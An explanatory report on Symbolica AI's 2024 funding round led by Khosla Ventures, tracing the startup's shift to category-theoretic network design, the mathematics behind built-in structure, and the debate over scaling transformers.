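# Symbolica AI's 2024 funding round led by Khosla Ventures

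## The April 2024 funding round and what the money was for

George Morgan, a former engineer on Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, founded the artificial intelligence startup Symbolica AI in 2022. The company worked out of public view until 9 April 2024, when it announced a $31 million investment round led by Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm. Khosla was also an early investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He put $50 million into the company in 2019, and Albergotti (2024), in *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI*, counted that investment among the shrewdest of Khosla's career. His investment in Symbolica funded research into a replacement for the technology behind OpenAI's products.

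That technology is the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other large language models. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. These language models learn to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Albergotti explained that earlier designs stopped improving once they reached a certain size, while transformers kept improving as they grew. AI companies therefore came to rely on scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more parameters, training data and computing power.

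Morgan's disagreement with scaling began at Tesla, where he started as an intern and worked for four years. Goldman (2024) reported his account in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer*, an article for the business magazine Fortune. Morgan watched the chief executive, Elon Musk, and the head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, try to fix the self-driving system's shortcomings with bigger models and more data, and in his view they failed. He thought more of the effort should go into the design of the network. When neither of them acted on his objection, he left. This is only Morgan's side, and Goldman quoted no reply from Musk or Karpathy.

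### The sums, the investors and the dates

Symbolica raised $33 million in total, $2 million in a seed round and $31 million in a Series A. A seed round is a startup's first outside investment, and it often pays for testing whether the idea works. A Series A is the larger round that usually follows, once the founders have early results.

Press reports of the launch give two different totals, mostly because they label the rounds differently. Tong's Reuters story, *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*, gave $31 million for the Series A. VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Transformers* (2024) gave $33 million for the seed round and the Series A together. Goldman called the full $33 million a Series A, although the same article mentions an earlier $2 million from Khosla. That label is almost certainly wrong, since Symbolica's research leads, Paul Lessard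 and Bruno Gavranović, also described a $2 million seed round followed by a $31 million round.

The reports disagree on the full list of investors. All of them name Khosla Ventures, General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures, and most add Day One Ventures. Fortune's *Exclusive Day One Ventures closes its third fund at 150 million* (2024) says Day One became known for its early stake in the personal-finance app Truebill. Tong's Series A list for Reuters, which came from the company, omits Day One. The firm may have invested only in the seed round, which would be consistent with VentureBeat's list of five investors for the two rounds combined. However, Goldman mentions only Khosla for the seed round and places Day One in the later one. McKay does the same in *Symbolica Raises $31M to Redesign AI with Structured Reasoning*, but that article reuses quotations from the Fortune and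 Reuters stories, so it is weak independent confirmation. It seems somewhat more likely that Reuters simply left Day One out.

Symbolica did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $31 million bought. The launch coverage did not break the sum down by investor. Khosla is often said to have "invested $30 million more", but that credits one firm with money that came from several. At the time of the announcement, Symbolica had 16 people, including several mathematicians with doctorates. VentureBeat reported that others had come from Tesla, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the machine-learning software firm ClearML.

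The investors had decided to fund Symbolica some weeks before the announcement. On 18 March 2024 the CyberCat Institute, a research group that applies category theory to the study of interacting systems, published *Learning with Invariant Preferences*. The post mentions in passing that Symbolica had raised "a big investment round", and places the round just after the company's February paper with Google DeepMind. If that order is right, Symbolica secured the money between late February and the middle of March, and announced it at least three weeks later. The post does not give the amount or name any investors, and it does not show that every contract was signed by then. But its author, who called Gavranović a friend, was probably well informed.

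### A change of plan before the money came

According to Goldman, Khosla gave Morgan the $2 million in seed money in 2023 to show that category theory could bring reasoning to AI models. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them and how those maps compose. The mathematician John Baez repeated this version the day after the launch in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), a post on the group blog n-Category Café. A day later, Lessard and Gavranović corrected it in a comment under the post. They wrote that Symbolica "was not started to improve ML using category theory", that the seed round was for work on symbolic reasoning, and that the original plan was to make learning more efficient through hypergraph rewriting.

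A graph is a set of points with links between pairs of them. In a hypergraph, a single link can join three points or more. Rewriting means applying a replacement rule over and over, wherever its pattern occurs. The Wolfram Physics Project, which tries to model physics in this way, offers a very simple example:

{{x, y}} → {{x, y}, {y, z}}

The rule keeps each link from x to y and adds a link from y to a new point, z. Applied to the single link {1, 2}, it gives {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Applying it to both of these at once gives the four links {1, 2}, {2, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 5}. The number of links doubles at every step, so a one-line rule soon builds a large structure, and a person can trace each part back to the rule. True hypergraph rules have the same form, with longer brackets such as {x, y, z}. Stephen Wolfram, who founded the physics project, was an adviser to Symbolica, but this rule illustrates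 the general technique and is not one of the company's own.

A notice Morgan posted in July 2023 supports the research leads' account over Fortune's. In *Symbolic Machine Learning Startup Hiring Researchers* (2023), on a chat server for users of the proof checker Lean, he described Symbolica as a research lab developing an alternative to neural networks "using hypergraph rewriting". He was looking for experts in term and graph rewriting, group theory, graph theory and theorem proving, and did not mention category theory. The notice should carry more weight than a summary from the week of the launch because he wrote it well before the Series A, when nobody had a reason to tidy up the story for the press.

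Lessard and Gavranović wrote that hypergraph rewriting had turned out to be unviable, but did not explain why. They said the company had changed direction about five months before their comment, or around November 2023. Gavranović had just finished a doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), on a category-theoretic account of neural networks, and the company reorganised much of its research around that subject. The two accounts of the seed money therefore differ less than they appear to. If the $2 million lasted through the winter, the last of it paid for the work Fortune described, though Morgan had not raised it for that purpose.

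Symbolica changed its approach to neural networks as well as its mathematics. In July 2023 Morgan wanted to do without neural networks, whereas the new programme, categorical deep learning, keeps them and uses category theory to specify their design. The 2023 notice had already promised an alternative to the transformer, so both plans had the same goal, which may be why the launch coverage conflated them. SiliconANGLE, for instance, described models that manipulate symbols, which is closer to the plan Symbolica had dropped.

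Lessard and Gavranović said two developments persuaded Khosla and the other investors. One was the categorical research itself, which included a roadmap for applying the theory and a paper written with Google DeepMind, *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024). *Position* proposes category theory as a common language for both a network's constraints and its implementation. Two of its six authors worked at Symbolica and four at DeepMind. Baez later wrote in *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) that the paper had pushed the company in its new direction. According to the research leads, however, Symbolica changed direction first, and writing the paper was part of the new plan.

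The other development was the engineers' progress on a text model that is not autoregressive. An autoregressive model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, writes one word or part of a word at a time and feeds each back in before choosing the next. Lessard and Gavranović did not describe how Symbolica's model worked or give any test results for it. They called this progress "independent" of the categorical work and said the company was only then developing a programme to merge the two. The text model, however good, therefore gave investors no evidence that category theory produces better models. In March 2024 the categorical programme was about four months old and rested on a theoretical paper, a plan and the people behind it.

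Khosla told Goldman that Morgan had "delivered" on the seed money "very credibly", which Baez took to mean that Morgan's team had written up a plan for using category theory in AI. Khosla admitted that he did not understand the DeepMind paper, but said he took very able people's interest in an idea as a sign that it was important. He gave Symbolica a "reasonably good shot" at a more efficient and more capable approach, while Morgan was "exceedingly confident". Khosla guessed that Symbolica was one of 40 to 50 AI companies he had backed since 2012.

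### Hiring, training and a first product

Khosla recalled that his instruction after the seed stage was to hire the best people in category theory. The day after the launch, Baez listed six openings in the UK and Australia. In *Symbolica* (2024), a thread on a chat server for category theorists, he mentioned other jobs that instead had "machine learning" in the title. General Catalyst's job board listed one of these, Symbolica's *Principal Machine Learning Scientist*, based in Australia.

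Symbolica's *Principal Category Theory Scientist*, the British advert for its most senior mathematical post, required a doctorate, at least five years of experience after it, and expertise in category theory or type theory (the related study of how to classify the objects a program or proof can handle), but only a strong interest in machine learning. The scientist would lead research projects, build a team and test theoretical models in code. They would also help with staffing and financial planning, which suggests that little of the organisation existed yet. A repost of the Melbourne version, Symbolica's *Principal Category Theory Scientist* (2024), lists a salary of $220,000. The mathematicians were the novel part of the plan, but six of them at that salary would have cost about $1.3 million a year, or roughly 4% of the Series A.

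By late May the company had appointed Dominic Verity, a category theorist at Macquarie University in Australia, as its "Director of Symbolics". In *Category Theory / Type Theory / Machine Learning research posts at Symbolica*, Verity (2024) invited applications until 9 June for research jobs at an office in Shoreditch, London, or remotely from Australia and nearby time zones. Baez later named Neil Ghani as another hire, in a post that also describes how Morgan and the category theorists eventually fell out.

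According to Verity's notice and the adverts, the laboratory was to work on code synthesis (having a model write programs) and theorem proving. Both suit the approach, because programs and formal proofs follow exact rules that a designer can write down in advance. The CyberCat Institute likewise argued that the new theory would let a designer build a programming language's grammar into a network almost mechanically. A coding assistant was thus a natural first product. Morgan told Tong that it would not launch until early 2025, because the company still had to hire people and train its model.

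Beyond the assistant, accounts differ on what Symbolica would sell. Tong described Symbolica as a developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, in competition with OpenAI. Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor three days later, said that Symbolica was not a direct competitor to OpenAI and that its core product would be custom architectures. A customer would state the constraints that a model had to meet, Symbolica would design a network to satisfy them, and the customer would train it. SiliconANGLE described a toolkit for building models whose decisions users could follow. Morgan told VentureBeat, "We're not building a model", but added that the company would turn one into a product.

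Most of these descriptions are consistent if the underlying product is a method for generating network designs. Symbolica could sell such a method as a toolkit or as a design service, and the coding assistant would be its own demonstration of the method. Reuters' description fits least well. Morgan told Albergotti that he wanted many small models, each better than OpenAI's GPT-4 at one task, so any competition with OpenAI would have been on individual tasks.

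Selling designs and selling a coding assistant are quite different businesses, though. A firm that sells designs leaves the cost of training to its customers, while one that sells a coding assistant has to train a model itself and win users from much richer companies. Goldman put the cost of leading transformer models at hundreds of millions of dollars in many cases, so $31 million could pay for a competitive model only if Morgan was right that built-in structure would make training far cheaper. The design business also had no precedent. Google, whose researchers invented the transformer, never treated it as a product and published it for anyone to use.

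## The investors' case: building structure into models instead of scaling them

George Morgan compared the AI research of 2024 to alchemy, telling Goldman that researchers throw ingredients into a cauldron without knowing how the resulting models work. Bruno Gavranović had already made the comparison in his thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, where he wrote that there was "no periodic table of neural network architectures". Chemists can often predict how a compound will behave before making it, and Morgan wanted engineers to be able to do the same with neural networks. He claimed that such networks would have four advantages.

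One argument for Symbolica's models was that they would need less data and computing power. The company called them structured models because their design encodes the known structure of a task. Chief executive George Morgan told VentureBeat that large transformers use computing power to learn structure "that we could have specified initially". If the designer supplies that structure, the model has less to learn and can be smaller.

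Morgan also claimed that reasoning could be part of a model's design. Any ability a language model has to reason comes from being trained to predict text. Morgan wanted to build rules for handling information into the architecture, the layout of a network's calculations, before training began. The forum thread *Any thoughts on Symbolica?* quotes the company's website from the time, where Symbolica promised models with "a robust and structured model of the world".

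Such models would also be easier to audit. Morgan called Symbolica's method "a one-way ticket" to interpretability, the ability to tell how a model reaches its outputs. He argued that anyone who can describe an architecture precisely can also describe what it is learning. SiliconANGLE expected this to matter most in healthcare and finance, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators may want explanations. Gavranović made the argument more carefully in his thesis, writing that regulation mostly deals with decisions a model has already made, whereas a formal language for describing networks might let people set rules for a model's reasoning in advance.

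Finally, Morgan expected many small, specialised models to each beat a general model at their own task, and to cost less. Albergotti, who interviewed him, agreed that narrow models had a big market, because businesses care more about reliability than about a system that can chat on any subject.

This last claim depends on the first, since a company can afford many models only if each is cheap to train. All four also depend on somebody knowing the structure of the task and being able to turn it into a network design. Engineers have long known how to do this for certain tasks, and one of the simplest cases is when the input is a list whose order does not matter.

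### A layer with 2 weights instead of 10,000

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In an unrestricted linear layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. Training has to find a value for each one.

Suppose that the 100 numbers are readings from identical sensors, listed in an arbitrary order. If an engineer swaps two readings in the input, the two matching outputs should swap as well, and the rest should stay as they were. This is an example of equivariance, the property that transforming a model's input transforms its output in a corresponding way. In symbols, a function f is equivariant if

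f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g of the relevant kind. Here, g is any reordering of the list.

This condition removes almost all the freedom in the weights. The sensors are interchangeable, so the weight from sensor 3's input to its own output has to equal the corresponding weight for sensor 7, and for every other sensor. Likewise, the weight from sensor 3 to sensor 7 has to equal the weight from any sensor to any different one. Only two independent values are left, and the whole table of weights has the form

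W = aI + b11ᵀ

The matrix I leaves each number unchanged, while 11ᵀ, a matrix of ones, replaces each number with the sum of the list. Each output is thus a times its own input, plus b times the total. With a = 2, b = 1 and the list 3, 1, 4, the total is 8 and the outputs are 14, 10 and 16. Reordering the inputs to 1, 3, 4 reorders the outputs in the same way, to 10, 14 and 16.

In *Deep Sets* (2017), Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues proved that a layer of this kind respects reordering if and only if its weights have this form. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) derives the same result by splitting a list into its average and the deviations from that average. The layer can only multiply each part by its own factor, which in the example is 5 for the average and 2 for the deviations.

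Engineers call this reuse of weights "weight tying." Gavranović (2024) explained in *Categorical Deep Learning*, a conference talk given a week after Symbolica's announcement, that it helps because a network has to learn each feature only once. In the sensor example, every reading helps to set the same two weights. But built-in structure helps only when the designer has described the task correctly. If sensor 7 turns out to be faulty, the layer cannot give it less weight than the others.

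### How much built-in symmetry saves

Zaheer and colleagues tested a related design, which ignores the order of its inputs, on addition. They trained networks on 100,000 lists of at most ten digits, each labelled with its sum, and tested them on lists of up to 100 digits. This design was much more accurate on the long lists than two standard networks that read the digits in sequence, although all three had similar numbers of layers and parameters. But the test suited it unusually well, because it has a built-in step that adds up its representations of the inputs.

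Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. They trained two kinds of transformer on about 400,000 simulated scenes to predict how rigid objects move and collide. One was a standard transformer, and the other had built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts in space, so that turning a whole scene would turn the prediction with it. The equivariant transformer was more accurate at every computing budget they tried, across a thousandfold range. It also needed less data, but the standard transformer closed that gap when they trained it for long enough on rotated and shifted copies of the scenes.

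The saving in money may be smaller than these results suggest. Brehmer and colleagues compared theoretical counts of arithmetic operations, but two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and their equivariant software was among the less efficient. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the common view that built-in structure helps only when data is scarce. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry even grew with scale in networks that predict the forces between atoms.

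Morgan's claim about data and computing power therefore has support in problems with exact physical symmetries. Even there the results are mixed, since Brehmer and colleagues noted that the makers of a prominent protein-folding model had found no benefit from equivariance and left it out. Symbolica, however, planned to work on code and mathematical proofs. A program has strict rules, but most of them are not symmetries, and swapping two lines often breaks it.

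### From symmetry to summing a list

Geometric deep learning, the established method of designing networks around symmetries, relies on group theory. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and always undone, such as rotations or reorderings. Many steps in a computation cannot be undone. For example, a program that adds 3 and 5 gets 8, and nobody can tell from the 8 which numbers went in. Gavranović called the restriction to reversible transformations the "major flaw" of geometric deep learning. His examples of what it could not handle included recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on a smaller piece of the problem, and programs that write to external memory.

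Category theory covers both operations that can be undone and operations that can't. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, such as sets and the functions from one set to another. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine to make a third arrow. Each object also has an arrow that changes nothing. A group is a category with a single object, in which every arrow has a reverse. Categories in general don't require arrows to have reverses, so they can also describe operations that can't be undone.

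One example is summing the list 3, 1, 4. A program can build any list by starting with the empty list and attaching items to the front, so it builds this one by attaching 4, then 1, then 3. Numbers have a corresponding starting value, 0, and a corresponding operation, addition. Category theorists call a set together with such a starting value and operation an algebra, so the lists and the numbers here form two algebras of the same shape.

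Summing is a map from lists to numbers that obeys two equations:

sum(empty list) = 0

sum(h attached to t) = h + sum(t)

Here h is a single item and t is the rest of the list. The calculation repeats one step:

- The empty list gives 0.
- Attaching 4 gives 4 + 0 = 4.
- Attaching 1 gives 1 + 4 = 5.
- Attaching 3 gives 3 + 5 = 8.

According to the second equation, attaching an item and then summing gives the same answer as summing first and then adding the item. Mathematicians call a map that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism. As with equivariance, an operation on the input corresponds to an operation on the output, but here the operation does not have to be reversible.

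Programmers call this kind of calculation a fold. Gavranović and colleagues pointed out that the starting value and the step completely determine a fold for lists of every length. Changing the step to "ignore the item and add 1" would make the fold count the items and return 3.

A recurrent neural network is a fold with a learned step. It goes through a sequence one item at a time and combines each item with a running summary of the others. A small network called a cell does the combining:

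f(h attached to t) = cell(p, h, f(t))

The letter p stands for the cell's learned weights. The same p appears at every step, so a list of a thousand items needs no more weights than a list of three. The designer fixes the repetition in advance, and training only has to find weights that make each step work well.

### What the position paper derives, and what others built on it

Symbolica's position paper with Google DeepMind presents this argument in its general form. Gavranović and colleagues first derive equivariance as a special case of a structure-preserving map. For example, if swapping the two pixels of an image must also swap a layer's two outputs, the layer has only two distinct weights instead of four. For longer rows of pixels, the same reasoning gives the convolutional layer, a standard component of image-recognition networks.

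The researchers then replace symmetries with lists, trees and simple machines that update an internal state. These correspond to existing types of network, with lists giving the recurrent network above. To handle learned weights, the researchers use functions that carry their parameters with them. They prove that, in this setting, the algebra allows a weight to be copied and used in two places, which engineers had treated as a practical technique. A more general result, linking a single cell to the complete network it generates, remains a conjecture in an appendix.

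The paper unifies networks under one theory, but engineers had invented most of them without it. The researchers did not train or test a model, so the paper has no evidence that categorical design makes a network cheaper, more accurate or better at reasoning than a transformer.

The researchers "hypothesise" that future networks could learn "verifiably correct logical argument, or code". They suggest a network that can learn only well-typed functions, meaning ones that accept and return the right kinds of data. That would rule out a large class of programming errors, but it would not guarantee a correct program, because a sorting function that returns its list unsorted is still well typed.

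The paper also lists self-attention, the transformer's method of relating each word to the others, among the designs that geometric deep learning already explains by equivariance to reordering. Transformers therefore have built-in structure too, and the dispute is over how much more to add.

A network can learn some structure without having it built in. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) covers 410 image classifiers and finds that model size, training data and training methods increased equivariance far more than a design change meant to do so. But learned equivariance is not guaranteed to hold on inputs unlike the training data. Gavranović accepted that transformers learn some symmetries, and cited this study in the discussion under Baez's post. He argued that recursion was different, and pointed to studies in which transformers had failed to learn it. His case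 for categorical deep learning is strongest on recursive tasks, because their structure is known exactly and training on more examples may not be enough to learn it.

Press coverage of the launch treated the paper as proving much more than it did. VentureBeat reported that it had "mathematically demonstrated" how Symbolica's approach could supersede geometric deep learning. That is fair if it means the new theory covers more cases, but readers could easily take it to mean the resulting models were better. SiliconANGLE went straight from the paper to saying that structured models can run on less data and computing power, which the researchers had not measured. Morgan went further than either, telling Albergotti that Symbolica could build an architecture to a customer's constraints and "we know it's going to work". The mathematics can ensure that a network meets its constraints, but whether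 it gives good answers depends on training.

Of Morgan's claims, the one about interpretability goes furthest beyond the theory. Adding 3, 1 and 4 is easy to follow because the repeated step is ordinary addition. A recurrent network's design also shows how information moves from one step to the next, but the learned cell that performs each step may be as hard to interpret as any other neural network. An auditor could therefore check the design without understanding what the cell had learned. The CyberCat Institute, which welcomed the paper enthusiastically, saw a similar limit. In a post, the institute proposed architectures that would provably act on preferences chosen by the designer, but warned that such a system would be only as safe as its internal model of the world was accurate.

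Symbolica later became more cautious. It says "success is not guaranteed" in *Neural + Symbolic*, a web page about its plan for a model that can write programs of any kind.

### Why the investors backed it

Khosla could not follow the position paper, so he judged the idea by the quality of the people it had attracted. That is a sensible reason to give an idea a hearing, but weak evidence that it will work. Symbolica had to abandon hypergraph rewriting even though it had attracted Stephen Wolfram.

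Khosla was "relatively bullish" on Morgan's idea and thought it would be a "significant contribution" if it worked. He still expected OpenAI to succeed with large language models, and said there was more than one way to make progress in AI. OpenAI already had a large, proven team when he backed it in 2019, but with Symbolica, one of his 40 to 50 AI investments, he was betting mainly on Morgan.

Christopher Kauffman, a partner at General Catalyst, focused more on the market. He told Tong that the industry was "contending with the limitations of transformers", both the cost of scaling them and their reliability. This explains why customers might want an alternative, but Kauffman's published remark did not address why category theory should provide it.

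Neither investor had to believe that scaling would fail. A venture investor can lose only the money invested, while a successful company may return it many times over. Suppose, for illustration, that a startup has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 times the investment, even though the startup will most likely return nothing. With that payoff, a 2% chance of success would be enough to break even on average.

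A large portfolio makes such odds easier to accept. An investor with 45 companies of this kind could expect about two successes, and would have roughly a 10% chance of none if their fortunes were independent. They are not independent, because a slump in AI spending would hurt most of them together. Symbolica did offer Khosla some protection if transformers stopped improving, since its stake in OpenAI would probably lose value just as an alternative became more attractive.

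Both investments could also pay off. OpenAI could go on improving its general models while Symbolica sold cheaper ones for tasks with strict rules, such as checking proofs. Khosla told Goldman that his willingness to fail allowed him to succeed, and gave OpenAI as his example. At the odds in the illustration, an investor would make the same bet twenty times even while expecting to lose nineteen, so we can infer little from Khosla's decision to fund Symbolica about how likely he thought it was to work.

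## The case for scaling and the doubts about Symbolica's plan

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when Symbolica announced its funding, had no doubt that larger transformers would lead to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Albergotti contrasted this view with Morgan's, using remarks Sutskever made on a podcast in 2023. Sutskever preferred to ask how much effort and computing power it would take to get there with a transformer, because he thought it unhelpful to ask whether the transformer was "enough". He accepted that a modified transformer might get there with less.

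On this view, a new architecture is worth the computing power it saves. If a structured model matched a transformer's accuracy with a quarter of the computing power, a laboratory with four times Symbolica's budget could keep up without changing its design, and the leading laboratories had far more than that. A saving that grew with scale would be harder to match, and researchers have found one in networks that predict the forces between atoms.

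Sutskever had an obvious stake in OpenAI's approach, and he later became less confident about scale. In November 2025, when he was running a new company, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that he did not think a further hundredfold increase would transform everything. He said AI was "back to the age of research" and that models generalised much worse than people. But he mainly doubted the benefit of training on ever more text, whereas Morgan objected to the architecture.

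### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), made the best-known general argument for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve if a team's computing power never changed, but far more power becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project.

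Many computer-chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds back progress.

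He listed symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, which sounds like a direct objection to Symbolica's programme. But he also wrote that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is a built-in symmetry, so vision networks still had some built-in structure after decades of growth in computing power.

Sutton has since put the point less strictly. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He also saw no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, although he said people attached to prior knowledge had tended to neglect learning.

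Sutton also does not think the lesson clearly favours large language models. They use enormous computing power, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. This view gives Symbolica little support, because Sutton objects that language models rely too much on what people already know, and Symbolica wanted to build in more of that knowledge.

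### A bet against Symbolica

In spring 2024, users of LessWrong, a forum known for discussing AI risk, debated whether the bitter lesson applied to Symbolica. In the discussion *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, one commenter said they would "bet against anything particularly commercially successful". When asked whether they based this on knowledge of the company's method, the commenter called it an "outside view", a judgement based on how similar projects had turned out, and cited the bitter lesson.

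Another commenter in the thread accepted that tools for writing code and proving theorems could sell, but pointed out that structured approaches had a poor record on tasks with "messy and chaotic" boundaries. For example, nobody can write down the rules that separate a sarcastic review from a sincere one. Symbolica avoided much of this problem by choosing code and proofs, but not all of it, because people ask a coding assistant for help in ordinary, imprecise language.

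One reply held that the bitter lesson did not strictly apply. Symbolica's models would still learn from data, so the company was "in the clear, as long as what they do is compute scalable". That is a fair reading of Sutton, and his later remarks support it. But the argument depends on the final condition, which a model that learns from data can still fail to meet. Recurrent networks, for example, learn from data and have a design that closely fits the structure of a list. They still lost out to transformers, partly because each step has to wait for the one before, so extra processors do little to speed up training on a single long text. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once.

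Built-in structure does not always have this drawback, as the equivariant transformer in the collision experiment showed. Symbolica had published no comparable test when the thread appeared, so the reply shows only that the company could be an exception to the bitter lesson. The original bet was safe anyway, since most startups never become great commercial successes, whatever their technology. Sutton's essay gives less reason to expect failure than the commenter implied, because he chose examples to illustrate a pattern and did not count the cases for and against it.

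### Two studies of what transformers fail to learn

Bruno Gavranović responded to the case for scaling by arguing that transformers fail to learn recursion. In the discussion under Baez's post, he treated this as a question of how many examples a network needs to learn a task, and cited two studies.

For *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained very small transformers, with two layers to read the input and two to write the output. One task was to add 1 to a binary number. The usual method starts from the right, changes each 1 to a 0 until it reaches a 0, and changes that 0 to a 1, so 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). The method is recursive because after each 1 it starts again on the remaining digits.

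The researchers altered the model's digits and position signals while it was writing, to work out what it had learned. When it wrote numbers in the normal order, it found where the changes begin, copied everything before that point, then wrote a 1 followed by 0s. This shortcut works for 1011 but fails for 111, which has no 0 to change and whose answer, 1000, is one digit longer. The model got every number made up only of 1s wrong. In 91% of all its failures, the answer was one 0 too short, which is the error this shortcut would produce.

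The other task was to list the items in a branching tree. In a tree with *a* at the top, *c* below it to the left and *t* below it to the right, listing each item before its branches gives *a, c, t*. The transformers could do this for trees they had not seen, because the items appear in that order in the written input and the model only has to skip the brackets. Listing the left branch, then the item, then the right branch gives *c, a, t*. The transformers failed completely at this. Zhang and colleagues suspected this order had no easy shortcut, since the model has to keep track of which items to return to. Yet a model trained to do just one step of the procedure performed well.

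The second study tested whether a transformer that knows the parts of a task can combine them with little additional training. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch, using Meta's LLaMA design, on four tasks and their parts. In one task, the model receives a row of words. It must jump from word to word by matching the last two characters of one to the first two of another, and write down the right-hand neighbour of each word it lands on. The parts include copying, copying in reverse and matching.

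The model learned all the parts. If it had reused them, it should have needed fewer examples for the whole task than for all the parts together. It needed about a million, roughly ten times as many, and learning the parts alongside the task did not significantly help. The other three tasks also took more examples than their parts combined.

Two further tests in the study bear on Symbolica's plan:

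- A simple search program with 121 adjustable settings learned the word-jumping task from a single example, because the researchers gave it the parts as ready-made operations.
- A transformer with only 28 million parameters learned the task from 300,000 examples when the researchers also trained it to predict intermediate results. The larger model scored 0% with that many.

The search program is the best evidence in either study for built-in structure, although somebody had to know which operations to supply. The smaller transformer shows that better training can achieve part of the same saving without a new architecture.

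Thomm and colleagues also tested finished commercial models by giving them instructions and worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro both scored 0% on the word-jumping task. On a related task that also involves reversing and counting, GPT-4 reached 42% and Gemini-Pro 9% with the most helpful instructions. A later version of the paper adds o1-preview, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It could not infer the word-jumping procedure from examples alone, but scored 70% when given a description of it.

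The recursion study offers little direct evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues tested what they called toy transformers and left large pretrained models to future work. A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), notes that a transformer has no built-in way to call itself, but that knowledge from pretraining makes the effect of this limit harder to judge. A large model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, which turns one long recursion into many short steps of the kind that even the toy model learned. The jump from 0% to 70% suggests that this helps a great deal.

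The finding about wasted data is harder to dismiss, because the 150-million-parameter model eventually learned the tasks but needed far too many examples. Thomm and colleagues backed it with a proof that, for some problems, networks that memorise training examples need vastly more data than an ideal learner. But the proof rests on standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, and it covers feedforward networks in general, so it is not specific to transformers. Neither study tested a network designed with category theory, but together they support Gavranović's claim that transformers learn some structured tasks inefficiently. Sutskever could accept that claim and still expect transformers to succeed, since he had already treated the choice of architecture as a question of efficiency.

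### Hype, and the worry that it might work

Outsiders could not check whether Symbolica had anything better than large transformers. Albergotti wrote that he had not seen the technology and could not vouch for it. He expected large transformers to keep improving in the near term, partly because people who had tried the unreleased GPT-5 told him it was much closer to reasoning than GPT-4. He also thought it might be clear in ten years that scaling had improved models only up to a point.

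Baez reported that some category theorists were worried about hype, but he was "more worried about what happens if this technology actually works!" He did not elaborate at the time. He probably had in mind the concerns he raised in his 2025 post on category theorists in AI, where he wrote that AI was mainly making rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. He added in the comments that safety seemed to be a lower priority than the race to develop AI.

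The person who started the LessWrong thread asked whether Symbolica's research would make AI easier to verify or contribute to "doom", the forum's shorthand for an AI catastrophe, by making systems more capable without making them correspondingly easier to understand and check. The replies dealt mostly with the company's commercial prospects. Symbolica was promising both cheaper models that reasoned better and models that people could audit, so success could have helped safety in one way and hurt it in another. If the savings came first, developers could use them to build stronger systems before anyone had worked out how to verify them.

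Category theory can also help make AI safer without making models more capable. The thread's author wondered what David Dalrymple would think of Symbolica. Dalrymple runs the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, and Baez listed several category-theory projects that it funds. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical proofs and models of the world to limit the risks from other AI systems. Its mathematics describes the setting an AI system operates in and what counts as safe, so it could be useful even if Symbolica's networks never outperform transformers.

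### What would settle the argument

The two sides disagree first about whether reasoning needs a new architecture. The strongest evidence for Symbolica would be a recursive task on which larger transformers stopped improving, even when they wrote out their steps, while a structured model trained on the same examples solved much longer problems. The case for scaling would be stronger if transformers solved long, unfamiliar problems in mathematics or programming. Results from a transformer that hands the recursion to an ordinary computer program would be harder to interpret, because the program supplies the structure.

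A fair cost comparison would include everything spent to reach the same accuracy, including the experts' time on design. Symbolica's savings would have to last as budgets grew, even after counting the cost of all the small models that replaced one large one. If the savings disappeared with more training, or if transformers became cheaper faster than structured models improved, scaling would be the better investment.

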